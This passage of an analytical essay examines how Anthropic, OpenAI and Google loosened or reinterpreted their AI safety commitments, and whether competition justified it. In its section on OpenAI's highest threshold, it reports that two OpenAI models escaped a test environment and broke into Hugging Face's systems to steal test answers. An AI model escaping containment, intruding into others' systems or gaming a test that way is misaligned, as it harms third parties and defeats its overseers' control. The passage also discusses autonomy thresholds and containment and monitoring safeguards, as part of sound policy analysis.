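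Gallagher selected cases in which companies appeared to break or weaken their rules. These cases show that companies can fall short of their written policies, but not how often they do. To measure that, researchers would need to check a random sample of commitments against companies' internal records.

### What the comparisons contribute to the four tests

Researchers can compare policy texts to establish whether a company relaxed a commitment, when it did so and whether it told the public, but the four tests require more evidence. For the test of need, they can check whether the change came shortly before a model that the old commitment might have delayed, but they cannot tell from the text how long the missing safeguards would have taken to put in place.

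Comparing successive versions of safety policies can also help trace one company's influence on another, since it shows which company adopted a provision first and whether another copied its wording. But this isn't enough to establish whether the second company acted because of the first, or whether the first company's place at the frontier mattered.

The Future of Life Institute comes closest to testing how safety policies are used in practice, because it examines companies' positions on regulation as well as their policies. It reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI gave the public reassuring messages that diverged from their companies' commercial behavior and from what the companies wanted from legislators. The institute is judging general conduct and does not record every occasion when a company had to choose between safety and revenue.

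Counts are least useful for the test of balance because they weight every change equally. In Zhu's data, Microsoft's change from two framework reviews a year to one is a single weakening, and so is Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause training until its security was good enough. Comparing the harm from these changes would require estimating how likely each commitment was to change a decision and how dangerous the decision would have been without it.

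## Anthropic's changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026 and gave reasons for most of the changes. This record offers more evidence than counts of weakened commitments, which cannot show why a company weakened them or whether those commitments were about to constrain it. Until 2026, nearly all the stated reasons were technical. Competition became a main reason only with version 3.0.

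### The disputed promise to stay behind the frontier

Some people who followed Anthropic in its early years understood that it would stay behind other laboratories. Critics have since complained that the company now pushes the frontier, and that nobody has explained what safety concern, if any, motivated the change.

Anthropic's public statements don't settle what it told people privately. In 2023, when explaining why it builds frontier models, Anthropic warned that too much caution would leave careful researchers far behind. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to hang back, although a company can build a frontier model for research without being the first to release one. Amodei writes that Anthropic's theory of change has not changed since its founding. But in the reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reprints, he describes the greater influence of a frontier company as a lesson he has "learned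 repeatedly". If he learned it after the founding, people who remember a more cautious early plan may be right.

No version of the Responsible Scaling Policy promises that Anthropic will stay behind the frontier. The policy limited how dangerous a model could be without matching safeguards, so Anthropic could lead by any margin as long as its safeguards kept up. Whatever its leaders once said about staying behind, they did not make it a public safety commitment.

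### Versions 1.0 to 2.2

The first version, published in September 2023, described AI Safety Levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined. In 2026, Anthropic said it had recognised from the start that it might be unable to meet some of the later requirements alone, but had hoped that by the time they applied, the world would see the danger and governments would help. The pause commitment therefore always depended on governments as well as on Anthropic's engineers.

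Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that the policy did not specify when Anthropic would stop scaling. It only required certain safeguards before further scaling, and the company was confident it could build them. Other critics pointed out that Anthropic could decide after the fact that a test had been too strict.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, broadened the exception for reckless rivals, which had previously covered only an extreme emergency. The changelog that Anthropic still reprints describes the most notable changes in that version but leaves this one out. It does explain several other relaxations:

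- Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. It would instead argue that each model was far enough from a threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or turn out too strict.
- A model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically. It led only to more testing and faster preparation.
- The company gave up a required sixfold margin between the models it tested and dangerous ones, saying that the science was too immature to predict the right margin.
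- It withdrew a promise to protect its existing models against distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model on another model's answers.

Some of these changes followed lapses. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin and that others lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. Critics said the company's red lines now depended on the personal judgment of Amodei and Kaplan, who had strong commercial reasons to release models.

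Version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, removed the requirement to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic developed models at the current one. Anthropic said this approach was needlessly complex because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same version added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also split the threshold for automated AI research into one for models that could do an entry-level researcher's work and one for models that could dramatically accelerate progress.

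Version 2.2 followed on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers the company's security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's refusals) was more likely to cause this than a theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal the model.

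### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, split that commitment into a plan that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do and a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

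| Subject | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons named in the thresholds | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Models that help novices make weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever rivals do |
| Theft of weights by states | A standard for more capable future models | A recommendation to the industry |
| What the company must show | That it meets the standard for a safety level | A strong argument that risk is contained, but only in some situations |
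| Missing safeguards | Pause training or withdraw the model | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| A reckless rival | Anthropic may lower its requirements | Anthropic may proceed, and must explain itself if it relies on the comparison |

For weapons that novices could make, Anthropic's plan is close to the recommendation. Anthropic expects to meet the recommended standard continuously, but it won't guarantee meeting it against attackers who keep adapting.

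The gap is much wider for models that could automate AI research. Version 3.0 recommends that a developer of such models make a strong argument that using or stealing them will not make anyone, even a user backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument must also cover malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and the possibility that the models have dangerous goals. At the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, assess its models' behaviour, improve its search for jailbreaks and publish the findings.

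These activities are worthwhile, but Anthropic could complete them all without achieving the recommended result. It could still be unable to argue that its models were safe, and the plan would not require it to stop.

#### The additions

In exchange, version 3.0 requires far more disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, the company must state whether it thinks it has crossed a threshold, whether it meets the industry recommendation for that threshold, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make Anthropic's contribution look small.

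The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals. Anthropic can change them, but says it will try not to lower a goal merely because the company failed to reach it. Anthropic reported that by 2 April it had launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, and the company replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

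External review is required only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its redactions would keep an outside researcher from judging the conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They comment publicly on its reasoning and on whether the redactions were reasonable, but they cannot block anything. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to go ahead, unless a comparison with rivals plays a major role.

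#### The three clauses about competitors

Appendix A sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

1. Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong argument. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
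3. Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Appendix A changes the default from delaying to continuing when Anthropic is uncertain about its rivals. Under the old escape clause, Anthropic had to hold back unless it could point to a reckless rival. It may now go ahead unless it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and it acknowledges that in many cases it will not have enough information.

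### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic had revised the new policy four times by July 2026. In version 3.1, released in April, the company confirmed that it was free to pause and clarified that its threshold for automated AI research concerned the rate of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. Version 3.2, later that month, strengthened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers, so management could no longer choose them alone.

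Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The earlier threshold covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one requires only consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but the model must be able to stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists. Because the new threshold requires less harm but more ability, it isn't obvious which of the two a model would reach first.

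Version 3.4, in July, revised the threshold for automated research again. A model now reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

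Anthropic also specified that the threshold is met only if overall progress accelerates. If progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to normal, the threshold would not be met, even though AI had doubled the pace. Anthropic set this condition because it wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, in which each advance speeds up the next.

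Version 3.4 also restricted who sees the full Risk Reports. Version 3.0 had promised unredacted copies to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted version, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. Fewer people can therefore compare the public report with the original and object if Anthropic redacts too much. But the company must now disclose every redaction in the public version.

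### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to help meet laws such as California's. In a list that Mowshowitz reprints, Calvin calls it a weaker alternative to the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it has no binding provisions on internal deployment. That would be a serious gap, because a developer can use a powerful model for its own research well before releasing it to customers. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended both the framework and version 3.0 of the policy as necessary for flexibility.

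The separation may also affect enforcement. If the Compliance Framework is the framework Anthropic publishes under California's law, the company may not face state fines for breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy changed four times in five months, so flexibility is an understandable aim, but it also makes the company's more ambitious promises the easiest to withdraw.

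### Whether the clause about leading now applies

On 10 November 2026, in an amendment to the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), an earlier amendment had said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Anthropic based the new statement on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. On 9 November, the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

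Anthropic had been close to the threshold for some time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

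The clause can require Anthropic to delay when it is clearly ahead only if it also has a highly capable model or is about to build one. The policy calls a model highly capable if it crosses the automated-research threshold, but Anthropic says it met that threshold through expected progress, which isn't tied to a particular model. The filing doesn't identify the future models or specify when they will arrive. The condition may be met, but Anthropic could dispute that.

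The other condition is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, but the public evidence suggests that one will. CA23 expects a lead of less than a month. In October, Anthropic itself said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched its Mythos models at exploiting software flaws (reported in Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). Hacking is only one ability, and skill at it is weak evidence of who will automate research first, but the near match makes a long general lead less likely.

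Anthropic has said that it is "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, but has not publicly indicated that it has invoked the clause. It postponed training its next model from November to January, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. But Amodei introduced the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps towards the law he proposes, so the postponement is not evidence that Appendix A required a delay.

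Even if the clause applied, it would not require a long pause. Anthropic would have to wait only while it had a significant lead, and waiting would shrink that lead. With a lead of one month, it would have to delay for less than a month, however dangerous the model was. The determination may have more effect on external review, which becomes compulsory if a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a highly capable model.

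### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is the fullest defence of version 3.0. He gives his own views, not the company's, and says he had pushed for the change for about a year. Only some of his reasons depend on competition.

#### A grey zone between safe and dangerous

Thresholds work well if a model is clearly below them one month and clearly above them the next. Karnofsky predicts a long period of uncertainty instead, and Anthropic says this period has already begun for biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that they were safe. But passing did not prove that a model would help someone build a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

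With ASL-3, the company dealt with this uncertainty by putting the safeguards in place as a precaution, and the burden was manageable. A precautionary pause lasting years would require the company to make enormous sacrifices based on evidence that would not convince anyone else.

A sole developer would face the same uncertainty about its tests, so this reason does not depend on competition. However, it supports better tests or a different trigger more directly than it supports dropping the pause. A policy could require a developer to slow down whenever it could no longer show that risk was low. The objection is that this would stop the company too often, and how much it loses by stopping depends largely on whether rivals continue.

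#### Pressure on the people who assess risk

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to find that its models were below the threshold, because a finding of danger could stop the company for years, and everyone involved in the assessment would know this. The judgments were subjective enough that this pressure could influence them. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating entry-level research, and that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

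Karnofsky's remedy is to let the company admit a danger without automatically having to stop. Critics can answer that a warning is of little use if it changes nothing. Competition explains only part of the pressure to keep going, because even a monopolist would lose revenue by stopping.

Events since February offer a first, weak test of Karnofsky's argument, which predicts that Anthropic will be franker once a finding no longer threatens to stop it. In November, Anthropic did declare, based on expectation alone, that it had met its most important threshold. But it did so in a securities filing, where withholding a material risk can bring legal trouble, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. METR also thought that the public version of the August Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

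#### Security goals out of reach

Karnofsky also complained that the old policy distorted Anthropic's safety work and would, within two years, require defenses against state attackers before Anthropic could build them.

The complaint about distortion concerns the policy's design, while the complaint about unreachable goals is mostly a form of the argument for staying at the frontier. If a security goal were currently out of reach, a company without rivals could wait until it was able to meet it, even if that took years. The goal becomes a reason to change the policy only because competitors would overtake the company while it waited.

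The RAND standard that Anthropic cited as currently impossible to meet was SL5, the highest. But version 3.0 recommends security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower, even for models that could automate AI research. RAND's judgment about SL5 does not establish how long it would take to reach the security Anthropic recommends.

Anthropic had also foreseen in 2023 that the later requirements would be hard to meet on its own. It discovered only afterward that governments were slow and the tests were ambiguous, so these were better reasons to revise the promise.

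### Criticisms and replies

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had described the old one. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Habryka gave a public example of a conversation in which Anthropic staff had presented the policy as binding. Another commenter said such statements were routine and considered the change a meaningful breach of promise, but accepted that the policy's text had always allowed revisions.

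Karnofsky relies on that text in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noting that it had long included a warning of revisions if other developers did not adhere to similar commitments. This is a good answer to anyone who says that Anthropic broke the written terms, but not to people who heard from staff that the company would stop, because a written right to revise does not cancel a spoken assurance.

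Whether the change wronged anyone also depends on who relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz examines how far Anthropic went back on its word, and observes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the commitments. Karnofsky, who has defended the change in the most detail, therefore did not give the original assurances.

Recruits are the group most likely to have relied on the commitments, since Amodei says many joined because of a particular responsible practice. The pause commitment was among the company's best-known practices. If it attracted staff who could have worked elsewhere, Anthropic benefited from the promise before it had to sacrifice anything to keep it, a pattern economists call time inconsistency. There is no public count of how many recruits cared about this commitment.

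A defender can reply that these employees joined to make AI safer and would not want the company to follow a rule that no longer served that purpose. This may be true of many of them. They could judge for themselves only if Anthropic told them plainly what it was giving up, which it did for the pause commitment.

Williams and Freund are closer to approving the changes than their worries about rivals and lost trust might suggest. They value the Roadmap and the Risk Reports for their transparency, though both documents rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. On balance, they prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice. They think the net effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies react.

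The first part of that test has gone moderately well. METR received a private version of the August Risk Report along with extensive internal data, and published its disagreement. This goes beyond self-reporting, although Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review. But the choice between an honest policy and an unkept one leaves out a third option, a strict commitment that the company keeps. Williams and Freund's preference is persuasive only if Anthropic would have broken the old promise, and the main evidence for that is Karnofsky's doubt that any frontier company would slow down much on its own.

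### Whether any commitment was about to force a pause

Public evidence from February 2026 suggests that Anthropic did not need to change its policy to avoid an imminent pause when it adopted version 3.0. The company had activated its ASL-3 safeguards nine months earlier and had just determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the next threshold for automated research. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. This requirement was unlikely to stop the company for long, because it published a report on the closely related risk of sabotage on the same day it made the determination.

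This evidence has an important gap because it does not include test results for Anthropic's stronger Mythos models. Anthropic already had these models in February and held them back from general release until June while it improved its safeguards against cyberattacks, as Constantin reported. None of the thresholds in version 3.0 covers cyberattacks, so the policy did not require the delay. But internal tests of Mythos might have shown that Anthropic was closer to the old thresholds for weapons or automated research than the results for Opus 4.6 suggested. To show that the old policy was about to constrain it, Anthropic would need to publish the Mythos results and a schedule for the missing safeguards.

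The determination in November makes Karnofsky's forecast look better. The old policy had a similar threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and called for protection against state-level thieves once that threshold was met. If Anthropic had kept the old text, it might have had to choose between pausing and invoking the escape clause within about nine months, well inside his two years. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic has redefined the threshold twice since February and says it met the new one on the basis of what it expects. The comparison also doesn't show how long the security work would have taken. The company has chosen to delay its next model by at least six weeks, which suggests it doesn't think every delay would make it lose its position.

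The two 2025 changes came much closer to a deadline. Anthropic ended the duty to define its next level of tests less than two months before it activated ASL-3, and it narrowed the security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. If its security could not yet stop sophisticated insiders, the older wording might have delayed that release or required substitute measures. Anthropic did not claim that it needed either change to keep up with rivals, and its argument about insiders may well be sound. It could show that the release did not depend on the second change by publishing an assessment of its May 2025 security against the older wording.

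## Policy changes at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's competitors have also loosened safety commitments, and some did so before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. OpenAI and Google justified some of their changes with reasons similar to the frontier argument. Meta and xAI gave little or no explanation for theirs.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to help, rather than compete with, a safety-minded rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), because OpenAI feared a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It would work out the details case by case, but the promise might typically take effect once the rival had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

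OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI, and to help it instead, is compatible with the charter's claim that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge. OpenAI would stay at the frontier to have influence, and it named in advance a situation in which it would give up its place, which defenders of the frontier argument rarely do. However, OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI.

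OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published five new principles on 26 April 2026 that do not include the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He does not say what would start such a period or that OpenAI would stop competing. His general reason for changing principles is that the company must update its positions as it learns. He does not mention the old promise or cite competition, so he is not making the frontier argument.

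OpenAI kept the charter on its website after publishing the new principles, so it has not formally withdrawn the clause. But Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why" the company's operating principles change, and OpenAI could easily say whether the clause still applies. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the clause's condition, so the clause has had no visible effect on how anyone builds AI.

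### From capped returns to ordinary shares

In its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI describes the charter clause and the cap on investors' returns as two ways of giving the company good incentives. OpenAI says that without a cap, it might try to capture value "without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. By this account, the cap was a safety commitment as well as a financial arrangement.

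OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and kept the power to appoint its directors. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the directors must consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety and security, and a committee of the Foundation can halt a release. These controls may partly make up for the loss of the cap, but the cap limited every investor's financial incentive automatically, whereas the committee has to decide to act against the company's commercial interests.

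When OpenAI proposed restructuring in December 2024, it said that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares. This is a financial version of the frontier argument, in which OpenAI needed the money to stay at the frontier and pursue its mission there. There is some evidence of this need from before the decision, when SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, reserved the right to cut its investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. This shows that keeping the old structure would have been expensive, but not that OpenAI would have fallen out of the leading group or that investors would have rejected a higher cap on their returns.

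OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the wording year by year and finds that in 2024 OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. These changes are weak evidence of a shift in priorities, because the 2018 charter describes the mission in almost the same words and deals with safety separately.

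### The promise of 20 percent of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised that over the next four years the team would get 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had already secured.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had already secured, not of what it would buy later. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and so owed the team 20. If it used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 1,500 units over the four years, and the team's 20 would be about 1.3 percent of the total.

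OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned. That month Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this. If the report is right, OpenAI broke this promise rather than relaxing it, since it did not announce new terms or a reason for them.

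OpenAI did not invoke the frontier argument in this case, but the case bears on it. Defenders of the argument say that a company at the frontier can use its computing power and strongest models for safety research. OpenAI was arguably the leading developer in 2023 and had said how much computing power it would devote to that research. Its position gave it the means to keep the promise, but also profitable uses for the same chips.

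### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, made no exception for what competitors did. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, has a section on "marginal risk", the danger that one company's model adds to the danger already present. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable protection. It must first confirm this rigorously, and it must then meet three conditions:

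- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presents the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". The framework itself explains that a careless release by another developer could raise the danger for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. For example, if anyone can get help with a cyberattack from an unguarded model, OpenAI prevents fewer attacks by refusing to give the same help.

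OpenAI's argument differs from the frontier argument. It claims only that strict safeguards would achieve less, not that they would make OpenAI lose its position or that its position makes others safer. That claim could be true even for a company with no influence, and it could be false for a very influential one. The excuse that someone else will do it anyway has the same structure, and both are weak if the company's model is more capable or has many more users than the rival's.

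OpenAI's clause is stricter in some respects than the exception Anthropic had adopted six months earlier. Anthropic could act when a rival was about to pass a threshold, while OpenAI has to wait until the rival has developed or released the system. But Anthropic also had to press the US government for regulation, a duty OpenAI did not accept. OpenAI had certainly seen Anthropic's text, because it notes in a footnote that two of its new reports parallel Anthropic's updated policy. It does not credit the exception to anyone, and the footnote does not establish that OpenAI copied it.

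The condition that OpenAI stay more careful than the careless rival is meant to avoid a "race to the bottom", but it may only slow one. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 10 on some scale and a rival released a model with safeguards rated 4, OpenAI could go down to 5, and so could every other company with the same clause. If the rival later dropped to 2, they could all drop to 3. They would still meet the condition, but the least careful developer would in effect set their standard. The condition about overall risk could stop this, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met it.

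OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, also considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models when it assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not apply the three conditions to that assessment, so OpenAI could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival without announcing that it had used the clause.

OpenAI's old ban on releasing models above "medium" risk applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so it could have released a dangerous model with good enough protections before or after the revision. Fortune (2025) made this part of the revision look more drastic than it was by contrasting the old ban with a new willingness to release "high risk" models that had appropriate protections. Fortune also described the clause about rivals as a willingness to release a "critical risk" model if a competitor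 had already released a similar one, but left out the clause's conditions.

Other relaxations attracted less attention. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers, explaining that it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. Under a new footnote, models derived from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Zhu found that the changelog did not mention this footnote. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the new version for its more sensible structure and for covering the risk inside the company from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

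### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The new framework had its first public test on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model reached the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking benchmarks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had High cybersecurity capability but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High.

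At that level, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of deploying the model without these safeguards. Because California law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, the Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had broken the law.

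OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate, replied that he did not find the text ambiguous.

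The framework partly supports OpenAI's reading. In the column that describes the risk, OpenAI wrote that a model skilled at hacking could escape its controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But the column that lists the required safeguards does not make them conditional on autonomy. Elsewhere, the framework lists a lack of autonomy as one of the claims OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should have argued in a safeguards report that its model lacked autonomy, rather than treating that as an exemption from the requirement.

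OpenAI also applied different burdens of proof to the two abilities. It assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but it relied on indirect tests to assume that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own interpretation.

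Nolan described the model as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding, but OpenAI said it had complied and did not cite competition as a defense. OpenAI may have broken the commitment or only read it narrowly, but it did not publish the narrower reading until it released the model that benefited from it. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### When OpenAI reached its highest threshold

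OpenAI's answer became harder to sustain in July 2026, when two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. The models reportedly worked independently for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that OpenAI's models clearly had long-range autonomy.

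Several experts also thought the models had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under the framework, OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate standards for safeguards and security. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about this. Johnston accepted that the wording could be disputed, because the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough to meet it.

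OpenAI did act on the threshold for a different model, Astra. In August, it said it could not rule out Critical capabilities and would slow Astra's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety.

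The pause is evidence that a written commitment can still influence a company under heavy competitive pressure. That evidence is limited because the Hugging Face incident had given OpenAI strong reasons to stop anyway, though OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident alone. The pause also fell short of a plain reading of "halt", since some Astra training continued once it met stricter controls, while other work remained paused.

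The order of events helped OpenAI avoid a formal conflict with the rule. It determined on 7 August that Astra might be Critical and restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it designated the model Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and announced in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI did not invoke the clause about careless rivals in either statement. It had therefore not needed the clause so far, although it might have used it if the safeguards had taken much longer.

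The 2025 framework also says OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. Instead, OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework, and the latest version in Zhu's September collection was still the 2025 one. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and protects them against misuse after release.

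Two other developments make it harder to know how firmly the framework binds OpenAI. In May 2026, the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach but said that the Preparedness Framework included practices beyond what the law requires. As with Anthropic's two documents, keeping the two frameworks separate may leave the more ambitious promises without legal force. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

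### Google's weapons pledge and its safety framework

In June 2018, after employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its AI principles with a shorter set without the list. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and alignment with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

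Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, explained the change in a blog post. They described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead it. They said companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

This is the frontier argument applied to countries, with a democracy in place of the careful company and an authoritarian state in place of the careless rival. The democracy might lose its lead if companies refuse to help with defence. Someone who accepts those premises could reasonably conclude that an American company should do some military work. But they would need a further argument for dropping Google's whole list, since Google could have allowed defensive systems and kept its promise on surveillance.

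The case that Google needed to drop the pledge is weak. Google had kept it for more than six years while building some of the world's most capable models, and Hassabis and Manyika did not say that the pledge was about to make Google or the United States lose its lead. They also did not predict any particular change in how a rival or a government would manage AI's dangers. The pledge may have cost Google defence contracts, but a company can lose revenue from one line of business and still stay at the frontier.

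Google released the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework on the same day. In it, Google presented some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic divided its policy along similar lines a year later.

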